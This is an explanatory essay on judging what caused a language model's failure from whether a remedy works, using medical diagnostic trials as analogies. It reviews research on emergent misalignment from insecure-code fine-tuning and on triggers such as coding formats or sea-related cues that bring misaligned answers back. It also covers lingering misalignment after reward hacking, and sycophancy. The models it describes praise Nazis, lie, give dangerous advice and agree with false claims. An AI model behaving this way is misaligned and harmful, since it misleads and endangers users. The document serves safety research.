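P(R | not H), the probability that the remedy would work if H were false, is an average over the other explanations, weighted by their plausibility. A successful remedy can count only against explanations under which it would probably have failed. Suppose the developer assigns a 50% probability to the ratings being the cause, 25% to a lack of disagreement examples and 25% to pretraining. Suppose also that the remedy would work 90% of the time under either of the first two explanations but 20% of the time if the habit came from pretraining. After a success, the probability of the ratings explanation rises to 62%, the lack of examples rises to 31% and pretraining falls to 7%. The developer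 has good reason to doubt the pretraining explanation, but the ratings are still twice as probable as the lack of examples, because the remedy was equally likely to work under either.

### Acid-suppressing drugs as a diagnostic test

Doctors have measured these success rates for some treatments. In reflux disease, stomach contents rise into the gullet and cause heartburn, chest pain or other symptoms. Proton pump inhibitors relieve the disease by reducing stomach acid, and doctors often prescribe a short course to see whether the symptoms improve. Researchers can check the resulting diagnosis against other tests, such as inspecting the gullet with a camera or recording its acidity for 24 hours.

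Two figures describe how well the drug works as a test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who improve, and specificity is the share of people without it who do not. Glasziou and colleagues combined trial results and report a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 54%, so 78% of people with reflux disease improved on the drug, as did 46% of people without it. The likelihood ratio of an improvement is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, which is 0.78 / 0.46, or 1.7.

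*Diagnostic Accuracy of the Proton Pump Inhibitor Test in Gastroesophageal Reflux Disease* (2023) pooled 19 studies with 1,691 patients and analyzed typical reflux symptoms separately from chest pain that did not come from the heart. Sensitivity was 79% in both groups, but specificity was 45% for typical symptoms and 79% for chest pain. *Is proton pump inhibitor testing an effective approach to diagnose gastroesophageal reflux disease* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2005) pooled six placebo-controlled trials in patients with chest pain. The last column of this table shows the probability of reflux disease after a patient improves, if it was 50% before the test.

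| Patients and treatment | Improved, with reflux disease | Improved, without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms, drug (2023 analysis) | 79% | 55% | 1.4 | 59% |
| Chest pain, drug (2023 analysis) | 79% | 21% | 3.8 | 79% |
| Chest pain, drug (2005 analysis) | 80% | 26% | 3.1 | 75% |
| Chest pain, placebo (2005 analysis) | 19% | 23% | 0.8 | 45% |

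The drug helped the same share of reflux patients whether they had typical symptoms or chest pain, but improvement was much stronger evidence of reflux disease in patients with chest pain. This is probably because the two groups had different alternative diagnoses. Heartburn without reflux disease may come from another acid-related disorder that the drug also treats, while chest pain often has a cause unrelated to acid. The strength of the evidence from a successful remedy therefore depends on which other explanations are plausible, as well as on the remedy.

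The placebo figures show why a comparison treatment matters. About one in five patients with chest pain improved on placebo whether or not they had reflux disease, so that improvement did not indicate who had the disease. *Response of unexplained chest pain to proton pump inhibitor treatment* (2011) compares proton pump inhibitors with placebo. The share of patients whose pain improved by more than half was 56 to 85 percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo among those with objective evidence of reflux disease, and 0 to 17 points higher among the others.

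A treatment can be worth trying even if a patient's response to it says little about the cause. *Emerging dilemmas in the diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* (Kahrilas, Yadlapati and Roman, 2017) describes a study of 308 people with troublesome stomach or gullet symptoms, of whom 66% had reflux disease. The drug helped 69% of those with the disease and 51% of those without it, so an improvement raised the probability of the disease only from 66% to about 72%. Kahrilas and colleagues still consider a trial of the drug a simple and cost-effective way to manage typical symptoms, and they cite a calculation that it saved $348 per patient in other tests. Similarly, a developer can have good reason to release a repaired model without knowing much about why the earlier one failed.

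### What makes a data remedy specific

A remedy is specific to a hypothesis when it would probably fail if the hypothesis were false. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) designed such a remedy, using added data, in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They studied BERT, an early language model, on the task of classifying whether one sentence implies another. After fine-tuning on a standard dataset of 297,000 examples, BERT often treated two sentences with the same words as if they meant the same thing. For example, it wrongly labeled "The lawyer saw the actor" as implying "The actor saw the lawyer." On test cases where this shortcut gave the wrong answer, its accuracy was 28%.

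Min and colleagues considered two explanations: BERT might have learned too little grammar in pretraining, or it might have learned the grammar but not used it because the fine-tuning data rarely required it. Under the first, BERT would have to learn each construction separately from many examples. Under the second, a few examples of one construction should improve its handling of others. So they added a few examples with the subject and object swapped, and tested BERT on other kinds of sentences.

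Adding 1,215 examples raised BERT's accuracy on the difficult cases from 28% to 73%. Accuracy also improved on constructions absent from the added data, rising from 33% to 83% for sentences with relative clauses, such as "the banker who the tourists saw", and from 41% to 89% for sentences with prepositional phrases. These results would have been surprising if BERT had lacked the grammar, because so few swapped sentences could hardly have taught it how relative clauses work.

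They also varied the number of added examples. On test sentences with the subject and object swapped, accuracy was 53% after 101 added examples and 100% after 405. Increasing the number from 405 to 1,215 had only moderate effects, which were inconsistent across the kinds of test sentence. One would expect this leveling off if BERT needed only a small amount of added data. Adding sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement, so extra training on unusual sentences was not enough.

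BERT still got only 13% of the difficult passive sentences right, and Min and colleagues accept that it may not have known the grammar in these cases. This limit makes the result more convincing, because a remedy that improved everything would fit too many explanations. BERT also became less accurate on cases where the shortcut gave the right answer, so part of the gain may have come from a greater tendency to answer "no". But the best model's accuracy was similar whether the shortcut gave the right or the wrong answer, which suggests that it had largely stopped using the shortcut.

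Min and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that BERT had grammatical knowledge it wasn't using. The crowdworkers who wrote the original dataset had probably often reused a sentence's words when asked for something it implied, so the shortcut usually worked there. But the experiment doesn't show whether the dataset taught BERT the shortcut or merely lacked examples to discourage a habit BERT would have formed anyway, because swapped sentences would help in either case.

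It also matters whether the data works in the way the developer supposes. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) gave two older models a little training on tests they had failed, to learn whether the fault lay in the models or in their original training data. On a test of reasoning about numbers, one model closed the whole gap between its scores on the original test and the new one after 100 examples. This did not show that the model could reason about numbers and had only lacked practice, because three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the new test. For instance, about 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the right answer for 95% of those was "neutral". The model had probably learned rules based on patterns like this one. Its performance on the original test also fell substantially, which suggests that it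 had learned something peculiar to the new examples.

*How to gain evidence for causation in disease and therapeutic intervention* (Evans, 2022) recommends finding out how a treatment works by blocking one part of it and comparing the results. A developer could test the examples of polite disagreement this way, keeping the prompts, length and tone but removing the disagreement. If the chatbot still stopped agreeing with false claims after training on the altered examples, the disagreement was not what had repaired it.

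### Why broad fine-tuning is usually unspecific

Most repairs in practice are very different from Min and colleagues' experiment. The developer writes thousands of varied examples of the desired behaviour and trains the model until it passes tests that resemble them. This training directly rewards the right answers in the situations the tests cover, so it would probably work whether the habit came from the ratings, the fine-tuning examples or pretraining. Success is then close to certain under every explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the success is poor evidence about the cause.

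The examples also change several things at once. Besides disagreement, they may contain longer answers, a more formal tone, more careful reasoning or the style of whichever model wrote them, and any of these might reduce agreement. Training on something new can also weaken earlier habits. Researchers can test for this last possibility with control data, an equal amount of added data unrelated to the failure. If the chatbot also stops agreeing after extra training on, say, cooking questions in the same format, the repair is weak evidence about the role of disagreement. Control data serves the same purpose as the placebo in the chest pain trials, and it works best when it differs from the corrective data only in the content that is supposed to matter.

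Even if examples of disagreement reduce the habit more than control data does, that is not enough to identify the cause, because they might do so wherever the habit came from. Doctors could interpret an improvement on acid suppressants because they also gave the drug to people without reflux disease. Researchers can similarly test a data remedy on models whose failures have a different, known cause.

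A successful remedy is weaker evidence about the cause if the developer tried several. Suppose a remedy would work 90% of the time if the ratings caused the failure and 20% of the time otherwise. If a developer tries one such remedy and it works, the likelihood ratio is 4.5. The ratio falls to about 1.1 if the developer tries ten, each with the same independent chances, and reports the one that worked, because at least one would succeed about 89% of the time even if the ratings were not the cause. Developers naturally keep trying until the failure goes away, and a description of the final dataset doesn't include the earlier attempts.

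A developer can make a repair more informative by choosing narrower data and writing down beforehand where its effect should appear. If the chatbot can already disagree and only lacked examples of when to do so, a few hundred geography examples should also improve its answers about medicine and history. If the ratings taught it a strong general habit of agreeing, the same examples should help much less outside geography. These predictions could be wrong, since nobody knows exactly how far such training spreads, but because they differ, the result can be evidence for one explanation over the other.

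### What a failed remedy shows

The same calculation applies when the remedy does not work, and a developer can learn more from the failure of a broad remedy that was almost certain to work than from its success. In the example with success rates of 90% and 80%, a failure has a probability of 10% if the ratings were the cause and 20% if they were not. A failure therefore lowers the probability that the ratings were the cause from 50% to 33%, while a success would raise it by only three points. With rates of 90% and 20%, a failure lowers it to 11%. In the trial of acid suppressants for typical reflux symptoms, an improvement raises the probability of reflux disease from 50% to 59%, while no improvement lowers it to 32%.

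Liu and colleagues treated a failed remedy as evidence about the cause. Neither of their models improved much on sentences with spelling mistakes, even after more training on such sentences, and they took this as a sign of a weakness in the models themselves. They also checked a reasonable rival explanation, that the models read whole words and could not recognise misspelled ones. A version of one model that also read individual letters did no better, which suggested a deeper weakness. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applies the same method to a later model that judged statements about tables. Training on altered examples did not produce a model that could handle both the altered and the original tests, and the paper points to a need for "better models or training regimes". The failed remedy could not show whether the problem lay in the model or the training.

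Doctors run this risk when they use antibiotics to diagnose tuberculosis. When laboratory tests find no tuberculosis in a patient who has its symptoms, they often prescribe ordinary antibiotics that do not act against it, and take a failure to improve as a sign of the disease. *Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults* (Divala, Fielding and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doctors prescribe at least 26.5 million such courses a year, although the evidence for the practice is unclear. Their earlier *Sensitivity and specificity of using trial-of-antibiotics versus sputum mycobacteriology* (2018) lists ways it can mislead. An ordinary infection may resist the drug, so that the patient seems to have tuberculosis. Someone with tuberculosis may feel better, and so seem not to have it, because the drug clears up another bacterial infection or because of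 a placebo effect.

Data remedies can also fail for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. There may be too few examples, the training may change the model too little, or the examples may be badly written. In Min and colleagues' experiment, the smallest set of added examples, 101, left BERT's accuracy at 53% on a type of sentence, while four times as many fixed the problem completely. Someone who had stopped at 101 might have decided that BERT could not learn the difference. Before treating a failed remedy as evidence against a cause, a developer should check that the same data, in the same amount, can repair a model in which that cause is known to be present.

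## Experiments in which the cause was planted and then covered over

Researchers can be sure what caused a model's failure if they plant the cause themselves. They fine-tune one copy of a well-behaved model on data chosen to make it fail, and another copy on similar but harmless data. If only the first copy fails, the harmful data was responsible. The researchers can then apply a remedy and see how it affects the known cause. A developer who finds a fault in a finished model has to guess at the cause, and so cannot easily tell whether a remedy affected it.

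These experiments are good evidence of what a remedy can leave behind, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. A planted cause usually consists of thousands of similar examples at the end of training, while a habit such as sycophancy may come from varied data spread over several stages.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Most of this research builds on an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, and it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad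 behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained the same requests with secure answers. The other contained the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. The first control shows that fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the misalignment. The second suggests that the insecure code was not enough either, and that it mattered whether the user had asked for it.

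Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found an exception to the second result. GPT-4.1 models trained on the requested insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar classroom framing. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. In GPT-4o the rate with the classroom framing was only 0.3%.

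The basic effect also appears with other kinds of data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on either good or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the harmful advice, compared with at most 0.4% after training on the good advice.

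Harmful data has this effect only after enough training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result, tested 12 open models, and found that emergent misalignment appears after a model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping earlier can often prevent it. The failure therefore depends on both the insecure code and the length of training, and a developer who prevented it by stopping early would be wrong to infer that the data was harmless.

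### Benign data in the same mix

Dubiński and colleagues tested how adding benign data affects emergent misalignment. They first mixed harmful and benign examples in a single fine-tuning set. In one experiment the examples were recipes, and only those for fish and seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to three of them, at rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. These questions did not ask for recipes, so the model had learned more than to put poison in fish dishes. GPT-4.1's misbehavior was less dependent on these cues, appearing on several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

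Their main experiment used Betley and colleagues' insecure code. For the benign part of the mix, they took everyday requests from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4.1 answer them. They varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100% and trained at least three models on each mix, with different random seeds. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 100 times, first normally and then with a system prompt that asked for answers in a format resembling the training code. Another model judged the answers.

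The table shows the results, along with those of a second experiment in which the benign data came after the insecure code.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mix with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | Mix with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mix with 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
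| GPT-4.1 | Mix with 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o | None | Near 0% | 0% |

With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o would have passed the usual tests, but it gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time when the prompt resembled its training data. Even with 90% insecure code, it rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Its rate in the coding format also changed little between the two mixes, so the benign data seems to have affected which prompts triggered the misbehavior much more than whether the model learned it. On some questions, the rate in the coding format was higher at intermediate mixes than with more insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues checked this with six models at several of the mixes and concluded that it was not noise.

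The same general pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, and with bad security advice instead of insecure code. In that case, the misaligned answers appeared when the questions asked for an explanation for a beginner.

They suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples has two effects: it makes the model worse in general, and it teaches the model to behave badly in situations with particular features, such as a request formatted as code. Training on a mix of good conversations and bad code weakens the first effect, because bad behaviour in conversation no longer fits the data. It does not push the model to unlearn the second, because behaving well in conversation and badly around code fits both kinds of example. This is a hypothesis, but it agrees with the results for both recipes and code.

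Adding the everyday conversations stopped the failure on ordinary questions, even though they contained nothing about secure programming. Training on insecure code had caused the model to misbehave, but someone who did not know how it had been made might conclude that the cause was a lack of ordinary conversations.

### Benign data after the harmful data

In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign examples, which is closer to what a developer does after discovering a failure. They again used three random seeds. After 10,000 benign examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and 0.41% of their answers in the coding format were misaligned.

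This remaining rate is small, at about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three seeds). Dubiński and colleagues point out that it was ten times the rate on ordinary questions, but that comparison rests on roughly ten answers against one. The training had not restored the model completely, since the original GPT-4o's rate was 0%, but it came close even in the context where the failure was most likely to return. The result therefore does not support a general claim that further training merely hides a failure.

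The order of the data probably explains much of the difference between 22% and 0.4%. Benign examples made up 80% of the mixed set but only about 62% of all the examples in the second experiment, so a larger share of benign data does not explain the better result. In the mix, the insecure examples kept reinforcing bad behaviour around code until training ended. In the second experiment, nothing reinforced that behaviour after the first stage, so it could fade even though the later data contained little or nothing that opposed it directly.

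DeepSeek-V3.1, however, still gave some misaligned answers in the coding format after about 43,000 benign examples. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training with chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The amount of misalignment left after a remedy therefore varies widely, and may depend on whether the remedy covers the situations in which the model learned to misbehave.

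Dubiński and colleagues tested one remedy that added no examples. They put an instruction to be malicious into every prompt in the insecure code data, so that the model would connect its bad behaviour with that instruction. This greatly reduced misalignment on ordinary questions. But several harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be honest, brought misaligned answers back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

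### A remedy from an unrelated field

A very small amount of benign data can make emergent misalignment disappear from the usual tests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, 2% of the number that had caused the misalignment, the misalignment rate was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer.

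They then repeated the experiment with correct health advice instead of secure code. After a similarly small amount of training, only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), concludes that the corrective data can be unrelated to the data that caused the misalignment.

So the content of a remedy need not match the cause. If developers had found this model without knowing its history and repaired it with health advice, they might have blamed bad health advice in the training mix or a shortage of good health advice. Both explanations would have been wrong, because the mix that caused the failure contained insecure code and no health advice, and GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on either.

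The remedy may still match the cause at a more general level. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Bad answers in any field can strengthen a malicious character because such a character would be likely to give them, and good answers in any field can weaken it. The success of health advice fits this explanation but does not show which field the bad answers came from.

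The model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original field may come closer to reversing the harmful training, while data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of its effects to other topics. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps, although the main score had recovered within 35.

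A rapid recovery can also depend on the length of the new answers, not only on whether they are good. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter open model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 examples produced a dramatic recovery, and the model stayed well behaved even when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

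Their result is a reason to control for length and format when testing GPT-4o's recovery too, especially for health advice, which looks nothing like code. It does not show that length explains that recovery, because GPT-4o is a different model and Wang and colleagues trained it on different data.

### Telling suppression from removal

A remedy has removed the cause of a failure if the repaired model behaves like one that never saw the suspect data, in every kind of situation and when trained further. In symptom suppression, the model retains what it learned from the suspect data, which can bring the failure back. Some remedies fall between the two, as the small failure rate that remained in GPT-4o shows.

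Three kinds of observation help to distinguish them. Each requires a comparison with a clean model that has not had the harmful training.

| What to examine | Symptom suppression | Real removal |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in contexts like the suspect data | The failure returns | The model behaves like the clean one |
| Speed of relearning | The model relearns the failure faster than the clean one learns it | Both learn it at about the same speed |
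| Internal representations | Activity linked to the failure still differs from that in the clean model | The activity matches that in the clean model |

Testing in similar contexts gives the most direct evidence because it shows the failure itself. It works well for planted causes because the researchers know what the suspect data looks like. A developer who does not know which data caused the failure may never think of the right context. In the recipe experiment, nobody who was unaware of the poisoned dishes would have had a reason to add fishing to questions about unrelated subjects. Misaligned answers in one such context are strong evidence that the failure was suppressed, but good behaviour in a few contexts is much weaker evidence that it was removed.

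Relearning can reveal a difference without anyone guessing the right context, though it still requires data that teaches the failure. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain why two models with the same test score may relearn at different speeds. Let *S* be the probability that a model answers a question well. The probability of any particular answer *y* is then

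π(*y*) = *S* × *g*(*y*) + (1 − *S*) × *b*(*y*),

where *g*(*y*) is the probability of that answer when the model answers well, and *b*(*y*) is its probability when the model answers badly. A behavioural test estimates only *S*. Training on harmful examples lowers *S*, but it also changes *b*, making the kinds of bad answer found in the data more likely than other bad answers. Corrective training can bring *S* back to its original value without restoring *b*. The model then answers badly as rarely as it did at first, but when it does, it tends to answer as the harmful data taught it. In Huang and colleagues' theory, new harmful data then has a stronger pull because it already resembles the model's own bad answers.

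Researchers trained open models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters on harmful advice, then on correct advice until each model's misalignment rate returned to its original level, and finally on harmful advice again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model became misaligned in the last one. They found the same pattern when they trained models to give safe answers or write positive film reviews, reversed that training, and then repeated the original training.

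The repaired models also assigned a higher probability to the original harmful text than the base model did. In one run with the smallest model, the typical probability per token was 9.8% for the base model and 11.8% after 1,024 steps of harmful training followed by correction. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should not judge a repair by behaviour alone.

The misalignment test used only 44 prompts, so one answer could change the rate by more than two percentage points, and models that seemed fully repaired may have differed slightly. The correct advice probably resembled the harmful advice in subject and style, so part of the familiarity with the harmful text could have come from the repair. A model trained only on the correct advice would have been a better comparison than the base model.

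Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. They named one the "toxic persona" feature because it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and reducing it in misaligned models decreased the misalignment. Because changing the feature changed the models' behavior, it is more useful than a feature that merely accompanies the failure.

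The toxic persona feature could also reveal harmful training that the behavioural test missed. It rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. After the repair with health advice, the feature fell but did not return to its original level. That suggests the repair was incomplete, but the behavioural test also showed some sign of this, because the model still gave a few misaligned answers.

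A remedy can also work through a different feature from the one driving the failure. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, reports that training on bad advice strengthens malicious features and also weakens features associated with a helpful assistant. Restoring the most important of these helpful features brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But reducing such features in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the helpful features protect against misalignment, while the malicious ones drive it. Strengthening the helpful features can therefore stop the failure even if weakening them was not enough to cause it.

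Features are less useful for identifying the data that produced them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form or wording of the examples must therefore have mattered as well as their subject. The fine-tuning experiments cannot rule out that the original stories helped create the features during pretraining.

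## Synthetic data against sycophancy

The researchers who planted insecure code in a model's training data knew what had made it misbehave, but nobody planted sycophancy in ordinary chatbots, and its origin is still disputed. Developers have nevertheless had remedies for it since at least 2023. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes one tested at Google DeepMind. The team fine-tuned models on artificial conversations in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer, and most of the models became less likely to echo the user. The team also suggested why the models had echoed users. That explanation may be right, but the remedy's success is hardly evidence for it.

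### The PaLM experiment

Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models, which had between 8 and 540 billion parameters, with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is a kind of SFT in which a model is trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. The comparison used opinion questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had published in 2022. In each question, a user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose between two answers. Neither answer is correct, so the score is how often the model picks the one that matches the user's view. Without the biographies, the models had no strong preference for the matching answers.

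Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 26 percentage points. In the base models, which had no instruction tuning, the score also rose with size, by 19.8 points from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10 points from 62 to 540 billion.

Wei and colleagues then wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected nearly all of them when asked directly. But when a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too, even though they could recognise it as false.

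To make the corrective data, Wei and colleagues took labelled examples from 17 public datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review or whether one sentence implies another. They turned each text and its label into a claim, for instance that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, or into the opposite claim by adding "not". In a fixed template, the user gives a name and age, says they are a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, agrees or disagrees with the claim, and asks whether the model agrees. A program chose at random whether the claim was true and whether the user agreed with it. The user's opinion therefore did not help predict the correct answer, which the training always rewarded.

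They also removed claims that the model could not judge for itself. They drew 100,000 examples, deleted the user's opinion from each, asked each model about the bare claim, and dropped every example that the model got wrong. They reasoned that if a model does not know whether a claim is true, the correct answer looks random to it, and the example may teach it to guess. After training with the filter, the 62-billion-parameter model correctly rejected almost every false sum, but it behaved erratically when trained without the filter.

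Finally, they mixed five parts of this data with one part of the original instruction data and trained each model for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

On the opinion questions, the models' agreement with the user fell by 4.7 to 10 points. On the false sums, the three larger models became nearly perfect whether or not the user agreed with the sum. The new data contained no arithmetic and no questions without a right answer, so the models had learned something more general than the examples. The smallest model got worse and agreed with the false sums every time. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to tell true claims from false ones, in which case the filter had only kept examples it guessed correctly by chance.

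The synthetic data removed less of the sycophancy on opinions than on sums. In the smallest model, instruction tuning had raised agreement by 26 points, and the synthetic data lowered it by 8.8, about a third of the increase. Beyond 1,000 steps, further training slowly made the models more sycophantic again. But increasing the share of synthetic data in the training mix almost always reduced agreement on these questions, which is some evidence that the content of the examples mattered, and not only the extra training.

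The result on sums is harder to interpret for two reasons. Wei and colleagues never tested whether the models would still agree with correct sums, because the models could not reliably recognise them even when the user gave no opinion. A model that had learned to reject every sum would have scored perfectly, and a later dataset against sycophancy did teach a model to contradict true statements. The training template also looked much like the prompts for the sums and for the questions about language research, where the improvement was largest. The improvement was smaller on philosophy and politics, where the prompts looked different.

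### What the remedy could not test

Wei and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning had raised sycophancy because its data lacked examples that distinguish opinions from instructions. A model trained to do what users ask might then treat "I think this is true" as an instruction.

Part of this explanation has good support. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning added, and comparing the two shows that the tuning was enough to make the model agree with users more. The synthetic data fix adds no evidence for this, because the comparison came before it.

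The claim about missing examples needs separate evidence because the remedy did not test it specifically. None of the new examples contrasted an instruction to follow with an opinion to ignore. Every prompt gave the same instruction, to say whether a statement was right, and the training directly rewarded models for disregarding the user's opinion. Such training should reduce agreement with users whether that agreement came from instruction tuning or from something else.

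The base models' agreement with users also rose with size, by almost 30 points. A shortage in the instruction data cannot explain this rise, because the base models were not trained on that data. Wei and colleagues suggest instead that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. Instruction tuning might have a similar effect, because it makes models better at reading a question and choosing among lettered options. If so, the tuned models might have had the same tendency to agree as the base models but been better at picking the option that matched the user's opinion.

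A more informative experiment would be to repeat the instruction tuning from base PaLM, adding a modest number of examples in which a user states an opinion and separately gives an instruction. If the usual 26-point rise in sycophancy disappeared with these examples but not with control data in the same format, their absence from the original tuning would be a much better explanation. It would also be useful to test the original remedy on base PaLM, because if it worked equally well there, that would show it works without the supposed cause.

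### Training a model to match its own answers

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model against sycophancy without using correct answers. They asked it a question with no hint, recorded its answer, and trained it to give the same answer when the user hinted at another one, for example by saying "I like answer A". The model learns to ignore the hint, whether its original answer was right or wrong.

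A second version uses no answers and trains the model's internal activity instead. It reduces the average squared difference between the activity that the hinted prompt produces and the activity that the plain prompt produced before training, measured over the text that both prompts share at the end.

They compared both with two other remedies. One used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer to the plain question over the answer to the hinted one. The other used ordinary SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy on exam questions where the user suggested a wrong answer.

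| Model | Before | Matching answers | Matching activity | DPO | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the four open Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points, and changed accuracy on the unmodified questions by no more than 2.5 points in any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and its gains were small. Training it on the older model's answers cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

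In consistency training, the models supply their own target answers, so the training cannot have taught them the facts. They must already have been able to give better answers than they gave under pressure. Similarly, the experiment with a few swapped sentences showed that BERT had already learned some grammar. But consistency training does not show how the hint came to influence the models' answers.

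The two versions also changed the models in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers pushed the internal activity for plain and hinted prompts further apart, while training on activity did little to make the target answers more probable. Yet the results were almost the same, at 74.0% and 73.3%. Evidently, two methods can work equally well without making the same change inside the model, so their success is weak evidence of what had been wrong there. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably worse, so the same method can also have opposite effects in models with the same problem.

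Training that rewards a model for disregarding the user's opinion reduced sycophancy in Flan-PaLM, Gemma and Gemini. Flan-PaLM had gone through instruction tuning but no preference training, so preference ratings could not have made it sycophantic directly. Gemma and Gemini had gone through both. The training is useful because it works on models with either history, but for the same reason its success does not show whether preference ratings contributed to a model's sycophancy.

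### Origins that fit the same cure

At least four explanations of sycophancy are consistent with these results. It could begin in pretraining, since a writer's stated opinion is often a good clue to what comes next in a text. It could come from SFT examples in which the assistant affirms the user. Raters might prefer agreement, or the later optimisation might turn a slight preference for it into a strong tendency. These explanations could also all be true.

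The best-known evidence about raters comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data by 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness.

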